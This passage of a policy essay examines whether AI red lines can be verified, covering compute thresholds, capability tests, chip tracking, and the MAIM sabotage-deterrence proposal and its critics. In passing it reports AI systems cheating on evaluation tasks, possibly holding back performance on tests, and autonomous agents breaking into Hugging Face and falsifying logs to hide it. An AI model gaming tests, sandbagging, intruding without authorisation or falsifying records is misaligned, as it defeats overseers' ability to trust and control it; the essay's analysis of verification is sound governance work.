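The comparison with missile silos is also limited. The superpowers moved missiles underground to protect them from attack, so each side had its own reason to keep them there. A watermark gives an army no similar advantage, and if foreign inspectors can find marked systems, an enemy might too. Isolated networks are a closer comparison because armed forces already want them for security, but they can run the same models as civilian networks.

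The proposal is more promising for AI built into a weapon, such as a cruise missile's targeting system. Inspectors would have a physical object to examine, and the host could cover the rest of the missile. It is much less useful for a red line on what a general system can do, because a company's model could cross such a line without any military involvement.

In their chapter, Vaynman and Volpe also think a cartel could work only if no member can keep a secret lead for long, cheating brings only a limited advantage, and the rules do not expose corporate secrets that matter to members' wider position. A red line on advanced AI may not meet the first two conditions, because states are most likely to want one when they fear that a rival could gain a large and lasting advantage.

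In their 2023 article, Vaynman and Volpe suggest another way out of the dead zone, by limiting what states do with a technology instead of what they possess. They acknowledge the usual drawback of a red line on use, which is that the enforcer can respond only after the damage is done.

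## Whether an AI capability threshold can be measured

A red line on what an AI system can do, rather than on how a government uses it, needs a capability threshold that outsiders can check. The four main candidates are the compute used to train a system, its scores on tests of dangerous abilities, fully autonomous AI research, and superintelligence, usually taken to mean AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Training compute is the easiest of these for outsiders to estimate, but it is the least precise guide to danger.

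| Threshold | What an outsider could observe | How closely it tracks the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chip sales and large data centres; with access, what the chips are doing | Loosely, and less each year |
| Scores on dangerous abilities | Published results, unless the developer gives access to the system | More closely, if the tests resemble real harm |
| Fully autonomous AI research | Indirect signs, such as hiring or the pace of new products | Closely, for those who fear runaway progress |
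| Superintelligence | No agreed sign | Very closely, but proof may come too late |

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that chips perform while a developer trains a system. Analysts can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their working speed and running time. They often express a mix of chips as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them do about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day and take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

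Some governments already use a figure of roughly 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which AI systems deserve closer attention. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a commentary from the Geneva security institute GCSP, South Korea's rules use it as a reference point, along with a system's capability and its effect on society. A Chinese framework has a special tier for advanced systems near that figure.

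Proposals for international limits vary much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a limit. These four would prohibit training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Three of them also set a lower threshold, between 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP, at which licensing or monitoring would begin. The range is so wide that a government could find expert support for almost any limit it proposed.

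Training compute, as a proxy, produces both kinds of error. A company might use an enormous amount of compute on a system with no dangerous abilities. Another might get a dangerous system from a smaller run by using better methods or improving an existing model. As with the SALT II counting rule, false alarms matter little if they lead only to extra paperwork, but a great deal if they lead to an attack. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) used compute limits as an example partly because AI safety was too poorly understood to support a better rule. They added that future agreements might have to cover later training and the running of finished models.

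A fixed compute limit also becomes less protective each year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. In three years, a developer that stayed just under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP could build a system that would take about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. Koopmanschap and Barten describe this trend without measuring its speed, so the real decline could be faster or slower.

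To keep the same protection, the governments in this example would have to cut the limit to 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years. The limit would then cover more companies and universities, many of them doing harmless work. Chips also improve, so a training run of a given size fits into a smaller building. Nuclear inspectors have a more stable threshold, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't halve every year.

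### Tests of dangerous abilities

Tests can measure more directly whether a system could, for example, break into a computer network. But an outsider normally sees only the results that a developer publishes. Scher and Thiergart explain that for a foreign government to check them, both sides would have to be sure that the tested model was the one in use and that neither could steal the other's secrets during the test. The test would also have to measure the right thing, and they thought the science of evaluation was too immature to guarantee that for many important properties.

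Testers with good access to a system can still have trouble measuring its capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI systems, reports a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the system cheated by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the work. METR did not consider these figures robust.

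METR's highest estimate is more than 24 times its lowest. By comparison, American and Soviet officials quarrelled for years over estimates of nuclear test yields that were uncertain by a factor of about two. Taking more measurements would not narrow METR's range, because it comes from a disagreement about how to count tasks that a system passes by cheating. Testers don't learn from such a pass whether the system could have done the work honestly, which is a reason to score it as a failure. But an enforcer worried about cyberattacks might be alarmed by the cheating, because it can show that the system is good at finding flaws. A red line based on time horizons would therefore have to specify how cheating is scored.

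In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyber capability in the company's safety framework, and in September it placed the model at that level. The August statement meant only that OpenAI could not show that Astra was below the threshold. That is a sensible standard for deciding on stricter precautions inside a company, but it would be far too weak to justify a foreign attack. If rivals treated such statements as admissions that a model had crossed the threshold, developers would have a strong reason to stop making them.

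OpenAI also wrote the threshold it applied and can revise it. Another company could examine a similar model and reach a different result without either company being dishonest. A tested system, or the company or government that owns it, may hold back performance, so a low score is usually weaker evidence that a capability is absent than a high score is that it is present.

### Autonomous research and superintelligence

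Many people who worry about AI are more concerned about AI systems that do AI research themselves than about any single dangerous ability. Each system could help build a better successor, and progress might then accelerate beyond human control. Intelligence recursion, the fully autonomous version of this process, is one proposed red line.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies or nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

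The interviews suggest the transition would be hard to date. Seventeen participants described a gradual path in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of a research project, and eventually runs whole projects. One objected to treating self-improvement as something that nobody does today but somebody will one day switch on. If AI did nearly everything in a laboratory but a person still chose the projects, governments could reasonably disagree about whether the research was fully autonomous. A company could also keep one person in the process mainly to stay within the limit.

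Definitions of the threshold differ widely. Field and colleagues asked participants about AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to building the most advanced models, which a good coding assistant may already do. They took the term from an earlier author, who meant AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. They also quote an international statement from Beijing, which says that no AI system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". That wording could prohibit an unapproved minor software update, yet it would allow approved self-improvement even if progress became explosive.

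An outsider might not see the most capable systems. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced programming or research skills for their own use. They thought companies would want to protect a competitive lead, and might get more value from scarce chips by running their own research than by serving customers. Others expected the need for revenue to push companies into releasing such systems. If the systems stay internal, released models will be a poor guide to what a laboratory can do.

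Participants suggested milestones such as an AI system that writes 10,000 lines of code without an error, or a tenfold increase in researchers' productivity. Several mentioned METR's time horizons, and one wondered when these would reach 40 hours. Depending on how METR's tests are scored, GPT-5.6 Sol either falls well short of 40 hours or has already passed it. Outsiders could see more clearly whether a company had stopped hiring researchers, but that would probably happen some time after it stopped needing them. A company might also stop hiring because it was short of money.

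Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its own AI research and development is automated. According to the index it published in September 2026, its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of this work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If Claude overestimates its part in every project, rating more projects would not reveal the error. The seismologists who misjudged Soviet tests had the same problem until they found evidence with independent errors. Outside experts might provide such evidence by rating a sample of the same projects, but Anthropic would have to give them access to its internal records.

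Superintelligence is harder still to recognise, although governments have begun to discuss it. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that President Trump met Xi Jinping in November 2026 and afterwards said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The Chinese record of the meeting added little detail. A few days earlier, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, but it did not call for slower development.

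Two governments can both fear superintelligence without agreeing on what evidence would justify acting. People write the existing tests, and a test can't rank systems that answer every question correctly. An outsider might infer superintelligence from a burst of scientific discoveries or an unstoppable cyberattack, but by then the owner might be too powerful to punish or might have lost control of the system. A red line set at a nuclear test also comes late, but everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion.

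### What the researchers thought of red lines

Field and colleagues defined a red line for participants as a limit that should trigger "a big response by AI developers or governments". Participants were split on whether such limits were a good idea, and even supporters saw difficulties in applying them. Field and colleagues grouped these difficulties under specification, implementation and timing.

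A red line based on a vague phrase such as "autonomous self-improvement" is hard to measure, but replacing the phrase with a precise score may produce a threshold that has little to do with the danger. One forecaster said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. Nuclear red lines involve a similar trade-off, but it is probably worse for AI because nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, so a proposed score cannot be checked against one.

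A researcher at a leading company said it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules. Some participants thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Another difficulty was that self-improvement has no clear lower boundary, since even ordinary programming tools can make AI software run better.

If governments set a red line too early, they may block useful work, but if they wait too long, the red line may be useless by the time they need it. One participant thought AI might reach a threshold that now sounds alarming and turn out not to be "that big of a deal". An enforcer would then have to punish a harmless advance or drop the red line, and either choice would make its next warning less believable.

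One former company researcher compared red lines to "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A simple rule may be badly matched to the danger, but everyone can see what it requires and whether the enforcer applies it consistently. This transparency matters more between rival states, which have little reason to trust each other's judgement, than between a government and the companies it regulates.

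Almost all participants favoured transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research and more information about systems they use only internally. A government can learn a lot from such reports when the companies are on its own territory, because it can demand records and punish lies, but a foreign rival would still have to decide whether to believe the reports.

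The study is better evidence of which arguments researchers find important than of how many hold each view. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviewers found many of them through work on self-improving AI or personal recommendations. One person developed the categories for the analysis, and an AI system sorted the participants' positions on questions including red lines. The participants were experts in AI, not arms control, and they were interviewed before the measurements of 2026 showed how hard it could be to score a time horizon.

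### Graded levels and incident reports

Liu Chong, a scholar at a Chinese state-linked research institute, has proposed graded risk levels in place of a single red line. Grading suits a capability that grows gradually. Governments could request information at a low level, inspect at a higher one, and use sanctions or force only at the highest, so a mistake at a low level would do little harm.

Dividing a threshold into levels does not make the measurement more accurate. If the levels began at time horizons of 10, 50 and 250 hours, METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol would put it in three different levels. This would matter little if each level brought only a slightly stronger response than the one below, but a great deal if the top level brought an attack. More levels also give governments more boundaries to argue about, and a target could move up one level at a time, as Iran did with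 enrichment.

The United States and China plan to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, where crossing the threshold would lead only to a notification. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the two governments would have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. He said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

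It is easier to establish that an incident happened than that a system has an ability, because a victim can report the incident. Recently, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, so investigators cannot always rely on a system's own records. A threshold based on incidents also has the drawback that it takes effect only after something has gone wrong.

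### What outside verification could cover

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, separates declared from undeclared computing, much as nuclear inspectors separate the correctness of a declaration from its completeness. For declared computing, inspectors have to confirm that a company's chips did what the company says they did. For undeclared computing, they have to establish that the company has no secret data centres or other large collections of chips. The paper covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

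Chips are the easiest thing to count. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Only three companies make the memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. If governments could monitor these companies, they could follow new chips from the factory to a registered data centre. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden buildings, partly because developers are getting better at training a single model across several sites.

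Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has matched 15.7 million of the world's estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the data centres that hold about 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for the largest ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Most of those may belong to small firms with nothing to hide, but a state would need only a fraction of them for a secret project.

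Satellites can help find large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use around 10 megawatts, are still mostly detectable. The figure rests on one analysis, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four small sites are too few to establish where detection stops, and intelligence agencies may do better than a program built for open research.

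Smaller data centres are much more common than large ones, and from outside they look more like ordinary commercial buildings. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly visit every site above 10 megawatts, but would struggle to visit every one above 0.1 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

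How much this matters depends on the limit. At the working speed assumed earlier, a site with 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, about 290 days to reach 10²⁶, a month to reach 10²⁵, and three days to reach 10²⁴, the strictest of the proposed limits. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years the same site could match a system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today in about five weeks. Enforcers would have to detect smaller and smaller sites to maintain the same protection.

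#### Checking declared work

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check how a company uses them. Scher and Thiergart call one method compute accounting. The company keeps a record of what its chips did, inspectors verify as much of the record as they can, and the company shows that the unverified time is too short for a forbidden training run. Inspectors could repeat parts of the recorded work in a data centre that both governments trusted. No such data centre exists, and it would be hard to build one that rivals would trust with each other's secrets.

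Inspectors have to account for almost all of the chips' working time. Suppose a country declares a million H100s and inspectors verify 95 per cent of their time. If the country could put the remaining 5 per cent into one project, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations a month and pass a limit of 10²⁶ operations in two months. To rule out such a run over a whole year, inspectors would have to verify more than 99.2 per cent of the chips' time, or more than 99.99 per cent if the limit were 10²⁴.

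Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence that could support each other. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices, either to examine data passing between chips or to measure physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on people: protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues call these six layers "largely independent". If each layer caught half of all violations and the layers' errors were unrelated, one violation in 64 would escape all six. But several layers could share a weakness. Meters and data taps work only on chips that inspectors can reach, so neither would reveal much about a hidden site. Evidence from people could reveal more, but its value depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are.

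The devices would report whether a declaration was accurate without exposing the models, data or code. That could ease the problem that puts AI in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone", but both governments would have to trust the equipment, as with warhead detectors. Baker and colleagues also warn that monitoring could leak sensitive information or concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action the devices make possible.

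Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of the mechanisms they examined needed years of research. One promising design, a secure processor attached to each AI chip to check its activity, might take less than two years to develop and test. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately if governments let them in. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology.

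A lack of political will may therefore be a bigger obstacle than engineering, at least for the simplest measures. Both reports rely on a degree of cooperation that governments have not yet shown. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the US–China summit in September 2026 might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries could support.

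Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal of inspections as a breach, as nuclear safeguards sometimes do. But a company with valuable secrets has an innocent reason to keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres, so refusal would be weak evidence that it has a dangerous system.

Even inspectors with full access who checked every chip would learn only how much computing a country had done, not what the resulting systems could do. Baker and colleagues say that someone would still have to show that the technical rule addressed the danger. If a government proved that it had stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, a rival worried about autonomous research would still have very little evidence about whether the government's systems could do it.

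A state acting without an agreement would have even less evidence. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, rival powers would threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects. A state could estimate a rival's chip supply from trade records and find its largest data centres with satellites. But it would need spies, stolen files or the rival's own published assessments to learn whether the systems inside had crossed a capability threshold.

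## Threatening to sabotage AI projects: the proposal and its critics

A state can threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects without any agreement on monitoring them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that the leading AI powers already have the means and motive to do this. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that restrained nuclear powers during the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

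Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. They also reject an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence first, because China could see the site by satellite and would respond before the project was finished.

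### The argument for MAIM

The argument begins with the claim that a state that alone had superintelligence might locate its rivals' missile submarines or mobile launchers, or build a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues call the extreme case a "strategic monopoly", in which nuclear weapons no longer protect any other state. A lesser advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure, would leave nuclear deterrence in place but still let its owner subdue rivals.

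Other states might be at the developer's mercy if it kept control of a superintelligence, and everyone might be in danger if it lost control. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to act before such a project is finished.

They think rivals could detect such a project early and disable it. The most advanced systems need enormous data centres, and at most AI companies a spy would need only one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone to learn what the staff are doing. Data centres above ground cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still attack it.

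A government that expects rivals to sabotage its AI project has little reason to start it. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, this deterrence works without a treaty as long as each government understands that its rivals would respond this way.

They add that a project is at risk if *any* rival finds it unacceptable. Having several enforcers strengthens deterrence but also increases false alarms. Suppose each of five rivals, deciding independently, has a 40 per cent chance of sabotaging a project that crosses the line and a 10 per cent chance of sabotaging a harmless one. Together they would sabotage about 92 per cent of the dangerous projects and 41 per cent of the harmless ones. Deterrence depends on the gap between the two rates, which would grow from 30 to 51 percentage points, but a country that complied would still have a two-in-five chance of being sabotaged.

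### The ladder and the line

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder:

1. Espionage against developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), degrading its training or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks that delete code or disable a data centre or its power plant.
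4. Physical strikes on data centres or their power plants.
5. Broader hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think physical strikes are probably unnecessary and want states to develop more cyberattacks to avoid such strikes. They also want governments to explain the ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. Large data centres, they add, should be built far from cities. Most steps on the ladder are denial, because they are meant to make the AI project fail, while broader hostilities are punishment.

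Their main example of a red line is intelligence recursion, or fully autonomous AI research. They imagine a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. With 10,000 copies, its owner would have the equivalent of a million researchers. Even if progress were only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. They chose this activity because it could give one state an overwhelming lead, and because they think a state pursuing it at full speed would probably lose control.

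The proposal leaves its red line somewhat unclear. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an appendix to the proposal also lists expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack as critical capabilities. MIRI assessed the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence, based partly on work by the political scientist Michael Mazarr.

| Condition | MIRI's doubts about MAIM |
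|---|---|
| The target cannot reach its goal without crossing the line | AI research skills grow in small steps, along with general ability |
| The enforcer can monitor the line | A recursion might be too fast, and foreigners see less than the developer |
| The enforcer can communicate the line clearly | The proposal does not define it precisely |
| The enforcer is able to carry out the threat | Sabotage would probably only delay a project |
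| The enforcer is willing to carry it out | Open attacks could escalate, though a ladder may help to show resolve |
| The threatened cost outweighs the gain | A delay is a small cost compared with the hope of dominance |
| The target responds to costs and benefits | Cautious leaders might hold back, but frightened or ambitious ones might gamble |

### Whether superintelligence would bring dominance

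Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether falling behind in AI would be as dangerous as the proposal assumes. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States. If AI continues to improve at a manageable pace, there may never be a decisive lead, and a country that falls behind could steal the leader's model. Nuclear powers could probably also protect their forces well enough to retaliate.

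A commenter under their article, apparently a co-author of the MAIM proposal, accepts that states would have less reason to sabotage each other if the gap stayed small, but points out that recursion could turn a short lead into a large one. At ten times the normal pace, a six-month head start would be worth five years of ordinary progress. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that a government cannot stake its security on the hope that they are wrong. This is a good reason for governments to prepare, but it does not show that recursion will work as the companies expect.

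Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst who researched his essay at the RAND Corporation, wrote for the Modern War Institute that AI is likely to speed up rather than end the contest between hiding nuclear forces and finding them. The same AI used to search for submarines could also direct decoys that imitate them, or insert false images into a satellite feed. Any lead may be brief and hard to recognise. Rehman also notes that earlier general technologies, such as electricity, took decades to spread through an economy. The political scientist James Fearon also doubts that AI would undo nuclear deterrence.

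But governments act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller of RAND has argued that beliefs about AI may matter more than the facts. Those beliefs have varied considerably. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Chinese officials at talks in Switzerland in 2024 dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that President Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". A leader who believes this has equally strong motives to stop a rival and to race.

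Under the earlier rule for choosing between action and inaction, a leader who thought that stopping a real bid for dominance was worth 20 times the harm of attacking a harmless project would attack even if the chance that the project was a real bid was just under 5 per cent. Placing such a high value on stopping a bid makes MAIM's threat credible, but it also makes the threat more dangerous to states that comply.

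### What rivals could observe

Jason Ross Arnold accepts much of the case for MAIM but thinks the United States and China would monitor each other poorly. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he gives four reasons to expect both false alarms and missed advances. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was racing to superintelligence. They might also miss a new model design that did put China ahead.

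**Misleading proxies.** Arnold cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of progress that counting chips would miss. In January 2025 it surprised senior American officials with R1, a capable model that had cost far less to develop than its American rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues defend compute as a measure, citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its benchmark scores. But an enforcer would usually want to know which of two similar projects is ahead, and a correlation that high across models of very different sizes may not show this.

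A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before foreign agencies understood what had happened. A government that suspected this could wait for better evidence or attack at once. Each side might also try to strike first because it feared the other was about to attack.

**Dispersal.** When Arnold wrote, at least a dozen American laboratories were developing advanced models, some at several sites. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could help if development becomes less centralised. Arnold objects that such inspectors do not exist and might arrive too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that advanced development needs billions of dollars of hardware in buildings that give off a lot of heat. This answers the objection about dispersal for the largest data centres, but not for the research inside them.

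A spy who checks a rival's progress can also steal its secrets, so each side has reason to hide its work and spread false information. Hendrycks and Khoja are surely right that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology and prepare to attack it, but that doesn't mean the agencies will interpret the evidence correctly.

Hendrycks and Khoja also make a broader argument, that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Poor information could lead states to attack too early even if no one had proposed a deterrence framework. This is a convincing account of where the danger comes from, but a proposal to enforce a red line also has to reduce such errors. Most measures that might do so, such as inspections and an agreed escalation ladder, require cooperation. Hendrycks edits the magazine that published both Arnold's criticism and this reply.

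Rehman compares the problem with the discovery of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, which gave Washington physical proof that a bomb had exploded. Even then, some senior officials refused to believe that the American monopoly was over until they saw more evidence. Rehman expects no comparable physical proof of superintelligence, and thinks people may recognise it only gradually. Sarah Kreps has also warned about a long ambiguous period, during which governments might have to decide several times whether to act on evidence that never becomes conclusive.

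### Fast recursions and vague lines

David Abecassis, another critic, argued that a recursion could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections range from months to years. If those projections are right, a rival that noticed the recursion starting would have time for several sabotage attempts.

However, the start of the recursion might be hard to notice. MIRI, like most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, expects a gradual transition. The delay before a rival acts also matters more than it does with uranium enrichment. If research ran at ten times the normal pace and the rival took three months to detect the recursion and decide what to do, the developer would have gained two and a half years of progress. Sabotage could stop further work but might not erase what the developer had learned.

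The reply about speed therefore only partly answers the objection. A recursion that took a year could still produce an enormous lead, and a year is long enough to intervene. A slower recursion would be easier to interrupt but less likely to bring dominance, so the case for attacking it would be weaker.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja note that no rival seems eager to find out how destructive the attack would have to be, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use words such as "reasonable" without defining them. They concede that a line at "artificial general intelligence" would mean too little to guide anyone, but they think governments could begin with a vague line and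 clarify it through regular talks.

They are right that a vague line can deter, but violations are easier to establish in their examples than in AI research. Everyone notices a nationwide power outage, and a court can decide what is "reasonable" when two people disagree. A government accused of starting a recursion may honestly believe that it hasn't, and no court has the authority to settle the question.

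The power grid example also raises a difficulty for MAIM. If the threat of nuclear retaliation deters attacks on American infrastructure, it may also deter a cyberattack on an American data centre or the power plant that supplies it. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar threat in the 2018 American nuclear posture review as a reason to doubt that China would carry out its threats under MAIM. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

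### The circularity of threatening for inspections

Better information would ease many of these problems, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage could help produce it. A government that feared an attack might admit inspectors to prove that its data centres ran only ordinary services.

MIRI calls it circular to use threats to win inspections. A threat to punish violations works only if the enforcer can detect them, and under MAIM the enforcer needs inspections to do that. MIRI suggests that the enforcer would instead have to threaten assets not clearly linked to dangerous AI, for example by threatening ordinary data centres unless the target admitted inspectors. MIRI considers this unprecedented and expects governments to resist such blackmail.

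Hendrycks and Khoja instead describe a gradual process in which states begin with espionage and rough warnings, fear of sabotage persuades them to accept inspections, and inspections make more precise red lines possible. They argue that governments are unlikely to accept inspections quickly without such pressure.

This reply partly answers the charge. Under the earlier condition for compliance, imperfect evidence can be enough to deter, so a modest threat might gain the enforcer a little more access. But an enforcer with almost no useful evidence cannot start this process.

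The inspected state also has to trust the enforcer. An inspector who learned how a data centre was cooled and powered would know how to disable it, so the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control would be severe under a regime based on sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI inspectors that could report only whether a facility was building forbidden models. They call the idea speculative, and it would face the same trust problem as the warhead detectors.

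MIRI would avoid much of the problem by drawing the red line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Foreign governments could monitor these activities more easily, and sabotage would be more likely to work. But this would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI, including many that threaten nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to such lines if a red line at recursion turns out to be too late, but they would prefer governments to distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable ones.

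### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would succeed. A country could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move its training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. MIRI adds that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even the Stuxnet worm, the best-known precedent, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached.

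MIRI's essay reports that in tabletop exercises about an AI race, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects in secret. This slowed both projects but stopped neither. The essay acknowledges that the sample is small, and players can do only as much damage as the rules of the exercise allow. Still, the result shows what partial success might look like. A project that loses one month in every four, for example, takes four years to do three years of work.

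Delay may be enough for Hendrycks and Khoja, who hope to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on a regime they can verify. But a government that expects only to be delayed has much less reason to hold back. In a RAND analysis that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made the related criticism that a state loses about as much by stopping a project voluntarily as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try.

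The earlier condition for deterrence by denial supports them. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 100, a punished state loses its project and a further 10, and an innocent state has a 20 per cent chance of being punished by mistake. The enforcer would then have to stop about 93 per cent of violators to make complying the better choice. If a punished state lost a further 50 instead, the enforcer would have to stop about 73 per cent. A less reliable saboteur therefore has to threaten heavier punishment, which moves it up the escalation ladder towards broader hostilities.

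Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if a rival goes ahead. The rival may choose a safer method than recursion or divert money from research to protecting its data centres. Its refusal to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. The first two effects are plausible, but the third is doubtful because a government afraid of a mistaken attack would also have good reason to protect its data centres.

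They also say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it. That is true when the aim is to stop the project, but not when it is to warn the developer. Hendrycks and Khoja want to use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. But Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some cyberattacks partly because training is unpredictable enough to hide them. A developer that mistakes sabotage for a software fault will fix it and continue, without learning that anyone objected.

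In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja cited American action against Iran's nuclear programme as an example of disrupting a programme in advance. The comparison has become less encouraging since then. Unlike China or the United States, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The strikes of June 2025 left inspectors unable to account for its uranium, and a second war followed within a year.

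### Reassuring a state that holds back

Under MAIM, each power is both enforcer and target. It has to convince its rival that it will attack a dangerous project, that it will leave a harmless one alone, and that it is not running a dangerous project itself. The last is probably the hardest, because a government that sabotaged its rival's research while continuing its own would appear to be seeking dominance.

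Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot rely on a rival's promises about how it would use superintelligence. Russia, for instance, would not be reassured if the United States said its own purposes were peaceful. Hendrycks and Khoja regard the threat of sabotage as self-defence and say that a bid for dominance could itself be considered an act of war. Traditional international law offers little support for such sabotage, as with other preventive attacks, but they expect norms to change as governments come to understand the danger.

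Assurances about conduct that others can observe are more promising. A government could keep its largest data centres above ground and let a rival verify the amount, location and use of its compute. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a joint off-switch. Staying vulnerable in this way would make a country's assurances more credible, but would also leave it exposed if its rival's intentions changed.

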